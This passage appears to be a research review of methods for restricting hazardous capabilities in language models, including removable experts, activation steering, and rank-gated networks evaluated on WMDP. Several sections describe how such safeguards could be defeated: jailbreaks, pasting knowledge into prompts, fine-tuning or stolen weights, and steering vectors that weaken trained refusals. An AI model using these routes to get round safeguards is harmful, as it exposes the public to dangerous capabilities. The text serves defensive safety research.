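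The restricted skill is in the published file, but nobody can use it without knowing which weights to move. The method is closer to encryption than to the prompt keys in *SUDOLM*, because an attacker has to find the right arrangement of the weights rather than get an answer from a model that already works. Unlike with a hosted account, the developer can't cancel a leaked key for copies that people have already downloaded. Like adapters, the method restricts only what the model learns in the last stage of training, so anything dangerous it learned from public text before then is available to everyone.

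### Moving knowledge into removable experts

The routing methods and tiered models need pretraining from scratch. Jin and colleagues' method, REX, published in October, starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model. REX adds new experts, moves hazardous knowledge into them, and then lets the developer keep or remove them. The procedure has five main steps:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most compared with general text. Copy them as new experts and weaken the originals.
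2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, general text changes only the old ones, and the router learns to send each kind to its own group.
3. Remove the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to the rest, to clean up what stayed behind.
4. Put the new experts back and train the whole model to follow instructions.
5. Keep that model for authorised users, and remove the experts again to make the public version.

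The next table gives scores on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The last two rows show scores after instruction training on about 250 million tokens.

| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Intern-S2 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| REX, new experts in place | 80.8% | 61.9% | 71.0% |
| REX, new experts removed | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
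| REX, removed after further training | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU alone, after further training | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

These models are much larger than those in the other experiments, and the gap between having and lacking the experts is large. Removing the experts from Qwen lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by only 2.9 points.

Removing the experts explains only part of the drop. In Intern-S2, before any clean-up, removal lowered the biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. The RMU step then lowered it to 29.6%. Putting the experts back raised the score to 61.9%, so they contain much of the knowledge, but a good deal of it was also elsewhere in the model.

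The comparison after further training is also limited, because it shows only that a developer can continue training its own model without undoing the separation. Jin and colleagues trained the REX model with its new experts in place, so that the experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge the training brought back, and then removed them. They trained the RMU models directly. Someone who downloads the public version of the REX model does not have those experts, so any biology they teach it goes into the remaining weights.

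### Switching a part on for one request

A hosted service could use such parts without publishing anything. For each request, the server would look up the account's permissions and turn them into a list of ones and zeros, with one digit for each restricted subject. With GRAM, the chip would run the core for the whole batch and add the virology module's output only to the rows of approved users. Because the output is added row by row, requests with different permissions can share a batch.

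Removable experts would be even simpler to control. The router picks the experts with the highest scores, so the server can block the restricted experts by setting their scores to minus infinity for any request without permission. Jin and colleagues did this in some of their tests, and where they compared it with deleting the experts, the results matched within the margin of error.

Requests to a tiered model are harder to batch, because public and keyed requests need different weights at the same positions in the model. The server could probably run the unchanged 95% of the weights for everyone and the rest separately for each group, but that would need new software. The server would also have to keep separate caches for users with different permissions, as with any change inside the model.

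Extra modules take up memory even when few people use them. The four modules in the 800-million-parameter GRAM model add about 197 million parameters, or roughly a quarter. That still takes much less memory than a second full model.

If the separation worked at full scale, someone who jailbroke the model from an ordinary Fable account would get far fewer dangerous capabilities, so the filters could be looser. But someone who stole a Red Team account would still get the cyber module.

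### What stands in the way

The developer has to choose the categories before training. If a danger becomes apparent only after release, the knowledge is already in the core, and GRAM can't move it without another training run. REX could in principle move it in a finished model, but that would take more training and tests. A filter is much easier to change. In June, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable within three weeks of the government's order.

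Learning the categories from the data would avoid some of this. Ai2's *EMO* (2026) introduced a mixture-of-experts model whose groups of experts form during pretraining without human-defined categories. Users can run just 12.5% of the experts for a given task and get nearly the performance of the full model. This saves memory, but access control also requires that the rest of the model be unable to do the task without those experts.

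A deeper difficulty is that several fields can share the same skills. When Jin and colleagues removed the biology experts and cleaned up the model, biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline on MMLU, a loss that a medical student using the public model would notice. In the Gemma model, removing the cybersecurity experts lowered the score on school mathematics from 63.1% to 53.6%, although the two subjects have no obvious connection. Further training reduced the gap to about 2 points.

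Cybersecurity may be the hardest capability to separate. GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, while its core was trained on a large amount of ordinary code. Writing an exploit is mostly programming, so a capable core might be able to write one with the module off. Moving all programming into a restricted module would solve that problem but make the public model useless to most developers. Roland and colleagues, like Anthropic, accept that some capabilities may overlap too much for any method to separate them cleanly.

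Users can also paste the missing knowledge into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as filtering is, and recommend combining it with other safeguards.

The largest model in the GRAM experiments had 5 billion parameters. Among Jin and colleagues' models whose names give a size, the largest had 35 billion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Another difference is that commercial models go through long further training after pretraining, in which they practise following instructions and completing tasks. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation. If a model picked up its hacking skills while practising general software tasks, labelling the pretraining documents wouldn't be enough, and the developer would have to route the learning from those tasks too.

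## Changing the model's computation for each request

Roland and colleagues' removable modules work only if the developer builds them in during pretraining. A company with a finished model might prefer to change the model's computation for one customer and undo the change for the next. Researchers have tried two main ways to do this. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal state. Nested Least-Privilege Networks, which Rauba and colleagues proposed in January 2026, switch off part of the model's weight matrices.

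### Steering the internal state

As a model processes text, it keeps a vector h of intermediate numbers for each token, which each layer reads and updates. Steering adds one more vector at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv.

The direction v corresponds to some behaviour, such as refusing, and α sets the strength of the push. To find v, researchers often run the model on contrasting examples, such as requests it refuses and requests it answers, and subtract one average internal state from the other. As *GAPS* (2026) explains, steering needs no further training and adds little computation. The vector v can also differ between requests in a batch.

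Adding a steering vector to a model's internal state preserves the information in that state. If the state is (3, 5) and the vector is (−2, 0), the steered state is (1, 5), and adding (2, 0) would restore the original. Two requests that produced different states before steering still produce different states afterward, so any information useful for writing an exploit is still there. The change may cause later layers to produce a refusal, but a clever prompt might reverse it. Rauba and colleagues likewise argue that a steered model keeps the underlying capability.

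Steering may work better for loosening a model's restrictions than for adding new ones. Some approved customers, such as Daybreak Blue users, still meet trained refusals after the provider relaxes its filters. For these customers, the provider could in principle add a vector that weakens those refusals. This might let it avoid training a second model, though it would need to check that the vector didn't make the answers worse.

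The simplest methods change every number in the state at every step, whatever the user asked. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) criticises the "naive assumption" that every input needs this correction. A vector that makes a model refuse to write exploits might also make it refuse to share a cake recipe. If the contrasting examples also differ in tone or length, v can also change the tone or length of the model's answers.

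### Deciding when to steer

Conditional methods try to limit these side effects. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes one called CAST (conditional activation steering), which uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v says how to push, and the condition vector c represents the kind of request that should trigger the push. While the model runs, CAST computes the cosine similarity between the current state and c:

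cos(h, c) = (h · c) / (|h| |c|).

CAST steers if the similarity exceeds a threshold. For example, with c = (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5, CAST steers a state of (3, 4), which has a similarity of 0.6, but not a state of (0, 5), which has a similarity of 0.

Other methods vary the strength of the push instead of switching it on or off. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* multiplies the push by the output of a trained probe, so doubtful cases get a weaker push. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reduces the push when the state already matches the desired behaviour or when the request is unlike the examples used to find the direction. *GAPS* adjusts the push separately for each number in the state, at every step.

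Conditional steering can work well on a narrow task. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) used it on models that judge whether an argument is valid. The method used a condition vector to estimate whether the argument was valid, then steered the model's activations in one direction if it was and in the opposite direction if it wasn't. On a small Llama model, a variant called K-CAST raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

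That experiment improved a skill, so it doesn't show whether steering can withhold one from someone trying to get it. The condition, like any classifier, can't identify the user, so a provider would still have to check the account.

### Splitting a matrix into removable pieces

Rauba and colleagues want the server to take computation away instead of redirecting it. A layer turns an input x into Wx, where W is a weight matrix with d_out rows and d_in columns. They replace W with a product of two matrices, BA. Each row of A measures how much of one pattern is in x, and the matching column of B is what the layer writes when it finds that pattern. If aᵢ is row i of A and bᵢ is column i of B, the server can keep just the first g pairs:

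W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g.

The setting g runs from 0 to a maximum, r_max, at which the model uses every pair. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, so W(g) has a rank of at most g.

Suppose a layer has three separate directions, with strengths 4, 2 and 0.5. An input of 1 along each direction gives these outputs:

| Setting | Output |
|---|---|
| g = 3 | (4, 2, 0.5) |
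| g = 2 | (4, 2, 0) |
| g = 1 | (4, 0, 0) |

At g = 2, the third direction contributes nothing, however the user words the request. The stored numbers haven't changed, so the next request can run at g = 3.

But a hazardous ability may not lie in the direction that the server removes. For example, the third direction might help the model with French spelling, while exploit writing depends on the first two. The server can't remove only the first direction, because it always removes pairs from the end of the list.

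Any output of W(g) is a combination of the first g columns of B, and W(g + 1) can use the same columns and one more. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the settings are nested, meaning that every output the layer can produce at g is also possible at g + 1. Rauba and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models*, the earlier work behind the method, that nesting is guaranteed if the rows of A are independent. Otherwise it can fail. If rows 1 and 2 were identical, for example, the layer at g = 2 could write b₁ and b₂ only in equal amounts, so it could no longer write b₁ alone. Exact duplicates are unlikely in a trained model.

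### Training all the settings together

The factors A and B come initially from singular value decomposition, a standard way to split any matrix into directions ordered from strongest to weakest. Rauba and colleagues tried stopping there and cutting off the weak directions in small language models. The models' ability to predict text collapsed well before the matrices reached low ranks, because the original training had prepared the matrices to work only as a whole.

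So the method trains the factors at many settings. At each step, it runs the same text twice, once at the maximum and once at a lower setting g that it picks at random. It then minimises

L_total = e^(−s_max) L(r_max) + s_max + e^(−s_g) L(g) + s_g.

L is the prediction error at a setting, s is a number the training program learns for that setting, and e^(−s) is the weight on the error. For a given L, the expression e^(−s)L + s is smallest when e^(−s) = 1/L, so an error of 2 gets a weight of 1/2 and an error of 4 gets a weight of 1/4. This keeps the larger errors at low settings from dominating the training. The added s terms stop the program from shrinking both weights to zero.

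Rauba and van der Schaar measured the effect of the second run in an image-recognition test. A model trained only at the highest rank was right 87% of the time at that rank but averaged 48% at lower ones. A model trained with both runs was right 88% of the time at the highest rank and averaged 79% at lower ones. It also averaged 81% at ranks it had never trained on.

The method is meant to save computation, for example on a phone with a low battery. In one test, it halved the computation of a 2.8-billion-parameter model and lowered accuracy by about 5 points. This goal partly conflicts with access control. Training rewards the model for keeping as much ability as possible at low settings, because anything useful in the first few directions helps in both runs. If the training text includes material on hacking, training also pushes the model to keep that ability at low settings.

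The same pressure might occasionally help restrict capabilities. Common skills should end up in the early directions, since they improve predictions most often, and rare specialist knowledge might end up in the later ones. That would make an obscure fact about a virus much easier to restrict than the ability to write exploits, which consists mostly of ordinary programming skill.

### Whether the method avoids retraining

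Rauba and colleagues ask in their abstract how to enforce least privilege "without retraining or deploying multiple models". Once the system is in use, it needs neither, because the server can change g for each request without changing the stored weights.

But the developer must first train the factors. For their language-model experiments, Rauba and colleagues replaced the feedforward matrices, which process each token separately, and trained on about 1 billion tokens of general text. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) adapted a model with 1.7 billion parameters in 23 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. This training takes little compute compared with pretraining, and the developer does it once for all users.

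However, it produces a new model, because even at the maximum setting the server runs the trained factors instead of the original W. A company would have to repeat at least some of its safety and quality tests on the version its most trusted customers use. It would also need to check that training on general text hadn't undone some of the model's earlier training to follow instructions or refuse requests. Neither paper tests this on a commercial model.

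### Using different settings in one batch

To apply a setting, the server doesn't have to build a separate matrix W(g). It can compute the list of numbers Ax and set everything after the first g entries to zero before multiplying by B:

W(g)x = B(m ∘ Ax).

Here m is a mask of g ones followed by zeros, so it can differ between requests in a batch. However, the server needs a separate prompt cache for each mask.

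Memory can be a problem. At rank r, the two factors contain r(d_in + d_out) numbers, while W contains d_in × d_out. The two totals are equal at

r = d_in × d_out / (d_in + d_out).

If W is a square matrix of width 8,192, it has about 67 million numbers. Its factors have the same total at rank 4,096 and twice as many, about 134 million, at the full rank of 8,192. If W is four times as wide as it is tall, the factors have 25% more numbers than W at full rank. The chip has to fetch these numbers for every token, so the extra memory also slows down the answers.

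A provider could probably avoid much of this. After training, it could multiply B and A together, store the result as a single matrix, and keep only the factors for the directions it might remove. The server would compute the full output for everyone and subtract the removed part for restricted users. If the provider never removes more than 1,024 directions from the 8,192-wide matrix, the extra factors take up about 17 million numbers, or 25% of the matrix's size. The provider would need these factors only for matrices where some user has a restriction.

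### Brackets and allocation policies

Rauba and colleagues presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their first experiments tested a model on three artificial tasks: judging whether the brackets in a string balance, whether one string is longer than another, and whether a string contains a given sequence. They could make each task harder in steps, for example by nesting the brackets more deeply.

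On Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, accuracy on brackets fell from 99% at the full rank of 2,048 to 87% at rank 128. The drop was larger for hard strings than for easy ones. That makes it possible to use a low setting for easy requests and raise it only when necessary. Rauba and colleagues compared five policies for choosing the setting:

- Full privilege always uses the maximum rank.
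- Minimum rank always uses the lowest.
- The static policy picks the smallest single rank that reaches a target accuracy on separate validation examples, then uses it for every request.
- The incremental policy starts at the lowest rank and moves up one step at a time while the model is uncertain. It measures uncertainty as 1 minus the probability of the model's favourite answer.
- The jump policy also starts at the lowest rank but goes straight to the maximum if the model is uncertain.

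They tested each policy with accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. The table gives averages over the three targets for Pythia-1B on brackets.

| Policy | Accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Full privilege | 99% | 2,048 |
| Minimum rank | 87% | 128 |
| Static | 91% | 469 |
| Incremental | 90% | 240 |
| Jump | 90% | 315 |

At the 80% target, the policies mostly used low ranks. They differed at the 90% and 95% targets, where the static policy had to use a higher rank for every string, including the easy ones. The incremental policy used about half the static policy's average rank and was nearly as accurate, but it had to run the model several times on hard strings. The jump policy needs at most two runs per string.

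Rauba and colleagues conclude that the two policies that start low "consistently outperform" static ones on tasks of mixed difficulty, but their figures don't support this for the jump policy. On the task of finding a sequence in a string, Pythia-1B was right 90% of the time at an average rank of 859 under the jump policy, and 92% of the time at rank 597 under the static policy, which runs the model only once per request. Qwen2.5-0.5B, another small model, showed the same pattern on that task.

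The results also show that average rank is a poor measure of what a model can do. Llama-3.2-1B still scored 96% to 98% on all three tasks at rank 128, about 6% of its maximum. It kept almost all of its skill despite losing 94% of its privilege by the paper's measure. This is probably because the models were trained on these tasks at many ranks, including low ones where most directions are switched off.

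A policy that raises the rank when the model is uncertain is also risky as a security control. Suppose the server limits the rank so that the model can't solve a hacking problem. The model becomes uncertain, and the server treats this as a sign that the request needs more computation, so it raises the rank and lifts the restriction. To prevent this, a provider would have to set a maximum rank for each account that applies however uncertain the model is.

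### Suppressing a school subject

A single setting for the whole model lowers its performance in every subject to some degree. Rauba and colleagues therefore also tried a separate setting for each matrix. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, using the factors they had trained on general text, on biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics questions from the academic test MMLU.

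They first reduced one matrix at a time. Most of these reductions made no clear difference, but a few lowered accuracy in some subjects much more than in others. In each layer, reducing the matrix that turns the feedforward result back into the model's internal vector usually had the largest effect.

They then searched for combinations of cuts that would suppress chosen subjects and spare the rest. The search scored each combination as follows:

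score = average accuracy on preserved subjects − 2 × average accuracy on suppressed subjects − penalties.

A preserved subject could lose 1 point of accuracy without penalty, and each further point lowered the score by 1. A 3-point loss in physics would therefore lower it by 2, as much as the search could raise it by reducing chemistry accuracy from 100% to zero. The search built combinations one cut at a time, keeping the best eight at each step, and then adjusted the ranks.

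On Qwen2.5-0.5B, some settings lowered performance in chemistry alone and others lowered it in both chemistry and biology, with little damage to the other subjects. Rauba and colleagues call the evidence that this kind of selective control is feasible "overwhelming".

That claim is too strong, because the questions test school and university subjects, not hazardous skills, and some chemistry questions require the same arithmetic as physics questions. The description of the search also doesn't mention a separate set of questions for checking the winning combination. If someone tries hundreds of combinations on the same questions, the best score will be partly due to luck and will overstate how well that combination works on new ones.

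The probe test on the bracket task doesn't show whether such cuts remove knowledge or only hide it. The probe failed at ranks of 64 and below, but at those ranks the model also did badly when asked directly for the answer, so the test compares a working model with a badly damaged one. Someone who wants to withhold chemistry while keeping physics needs to know what a probe can find after a cut that targets only chemistry.

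### The test on hazardous knowledge

Patrikas Vanagas and colleagues addressed several of these gaps in September 2026. Vanagas was also an author of the original paper, so the new study isn't an independent replication, but its design is much stricter. Before measuring anything, they split each set of questions in half. They searched for settings on one half and tested the result once on the other.

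Vanagas and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, in which they could adjust 84 matrices separately. With ten levels for each matrix, there are 10⁸⁴ possible combinations. A profile is a combination chosen for a particular user, which the server would link to the user's account. They searched for profiles that would suppress the model's performance on the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, where random guessing gets 25% of answers right. They aimed to keep the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, within 10% of normal.

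| Subject of the profile | Accuracy on new questions without it | Drop on the search questions | Drop on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 65.1% | 7.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 16.0 points | 5.3 points |
| Cybersecurity | 41.6% | 3.4 points | −1.0 (accuracy rose) |

On new questions, the biology effect shrank by about half and the chemistry effect by about two-thirds. Under the biology profile, the model still answered about 61% of the new biology questions correctly. By comparison, removing REX's experts and cleaning up what remained lowered a much larger model's score from 81% to 32% on the biology part of the same test. Another version of the search by Vanagas and colleagues lowered biology accuracy more, by 8.0 points on new questions, but the model still scored far above guessing.

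The profiles weren't very selective either. On new questions, the biology and cybersecurity profiles each lowered scores on hazardous biology by 3.8 points, and the chemistry profile lowered them by 3.9. All three also lowered chemistry scores by about 5 points. The biology profile lowered scores on a group of unrelated subjects, including philosophy and American history, by 2.9 points, nearly as much as on hazardous biology.

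Repeating the work on SmolLM2-1.7B, a model from a different family, gave similarly mixed results. On new questions, accuracy fell by 6.1 points in biology and 2.5 in cybersecurity but rose by 4.1 in chemistry.

Cutting computation sometimes makes a model better at a task. When Vanagas and colleagues reduced single matrices in Qwen3, accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by as much as 4.3 points. A lower setting guarantees that less computation is available, but the developer still has to measure how each cut affects each skill.

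### Why cybersecurity was hard to suppress

Vanagas and colleagues found no cybersecurity profile that stayed within the limit for damage to ordinary text. The one they selected raised perplexity by 12% and had no effect on new questions. To find out why, they tested each of the 84 matrices at nine lower ranks, changing one matrix at a time. Among the cuts within the limit, a strong one affected cybersecurity only 36% as much as it affected biology and chemistry on average.

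Cybersecurity was harder to disrupt partly because the model knew less about it to begin with. The model answered 43% of cybersecurity questions correctly, against 68% in biology, and a cut can't disrupt an answer that is already wrong. Among the questions the model had originally answered correctly, cybersecurity was about as easy to disrupt as biology, and chemistry was unusually easy.

They suggest several reasons why cybersecurity knowledge might still be hard to remove with this method. It may be spread over many matrices, or lie in the early directions that the method removes last. It may also be in the attention layers, which the method didn't change, or it may overlap with general ability. They tested broadly for overlap with academic subjects and found nothing unusual about cybersecurity, but they didn't test ordinary programming, where overlap seems most likely.

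### Combining restrictions and sharing accounts

Some users would need more than one restriction. The server combines two profiles by taking the lower setting for each matrix. Vanagas and colleagues found that combined profiles generally suppressed hazardous knowledge at least as well as separate ones, but the damage to ordinary skills was less predictable. In SmolLM2, no single profile changed accuracy on the unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, while combining all three lowered it by 17.1 points.

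This can happen even if the effects simply add up. Suppose the model scores the right answer to a history question 3 points above the wrong one, and each of two profiles lowers that margin by 2. Either profile alone leaves a margin of 1, so the answer is still right, but both together bring it to −1 and the answer is wrong. A provider therefore can't test each restriction separately and assume that the combination is safe for ordinary use. With ten restrictions there are 1,023 possible combinations, so it would probably test only those that customers have.

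Users can also combine their access. If one account lacks biology and another lacks chemistry, two people who share answers can send each question to the account that handles it better. Access tiers based on filters have the same problem, and changing the model's computation doesn't solve it.

### What a determined user might recover

Vanagas and colleagues tested whether their profiles removed knowledge or only hid it. A filter lowers the accuracy of the model's answers but not the accuracy of a linear probe that reads its internal states. Under these profiles, both fell by similar amounts on new questions. The small part of the knowledge that disappeared from the answers therefore seems to have disappeared from the internal states too, at least in a form the probe can read. The probe could still read much of the remaining knowledge at the final layer.

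Neither team had people try to defeat the restrictions. Multiple-choice questions in a fixed format show what a model does when someone asks once in the expected way. Vanagas and colleagues leave open how well their profiles would resist someone who keeps adapting the questions. Rauba and colleagues warn that further training may also recover suppressed capabilities, which matters if a provider lets customers fine-tune the model or if someone steals the weights. A thief would have all the factors and could set g to the maximum.

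Rauba and colleagues also warn that providers could use the method for hidden censorship or discriminatory access. Even when a provider means well, a low setting usually produces a worse answer rather than a refusal, so users may not know that their answer was restricted. Anthropic's abandoned plan to lower the quality of Fable's answers without telling the user had the same problem. A provider could report the setting with each answer, but that would also show attackers which requests trigger a restriction.
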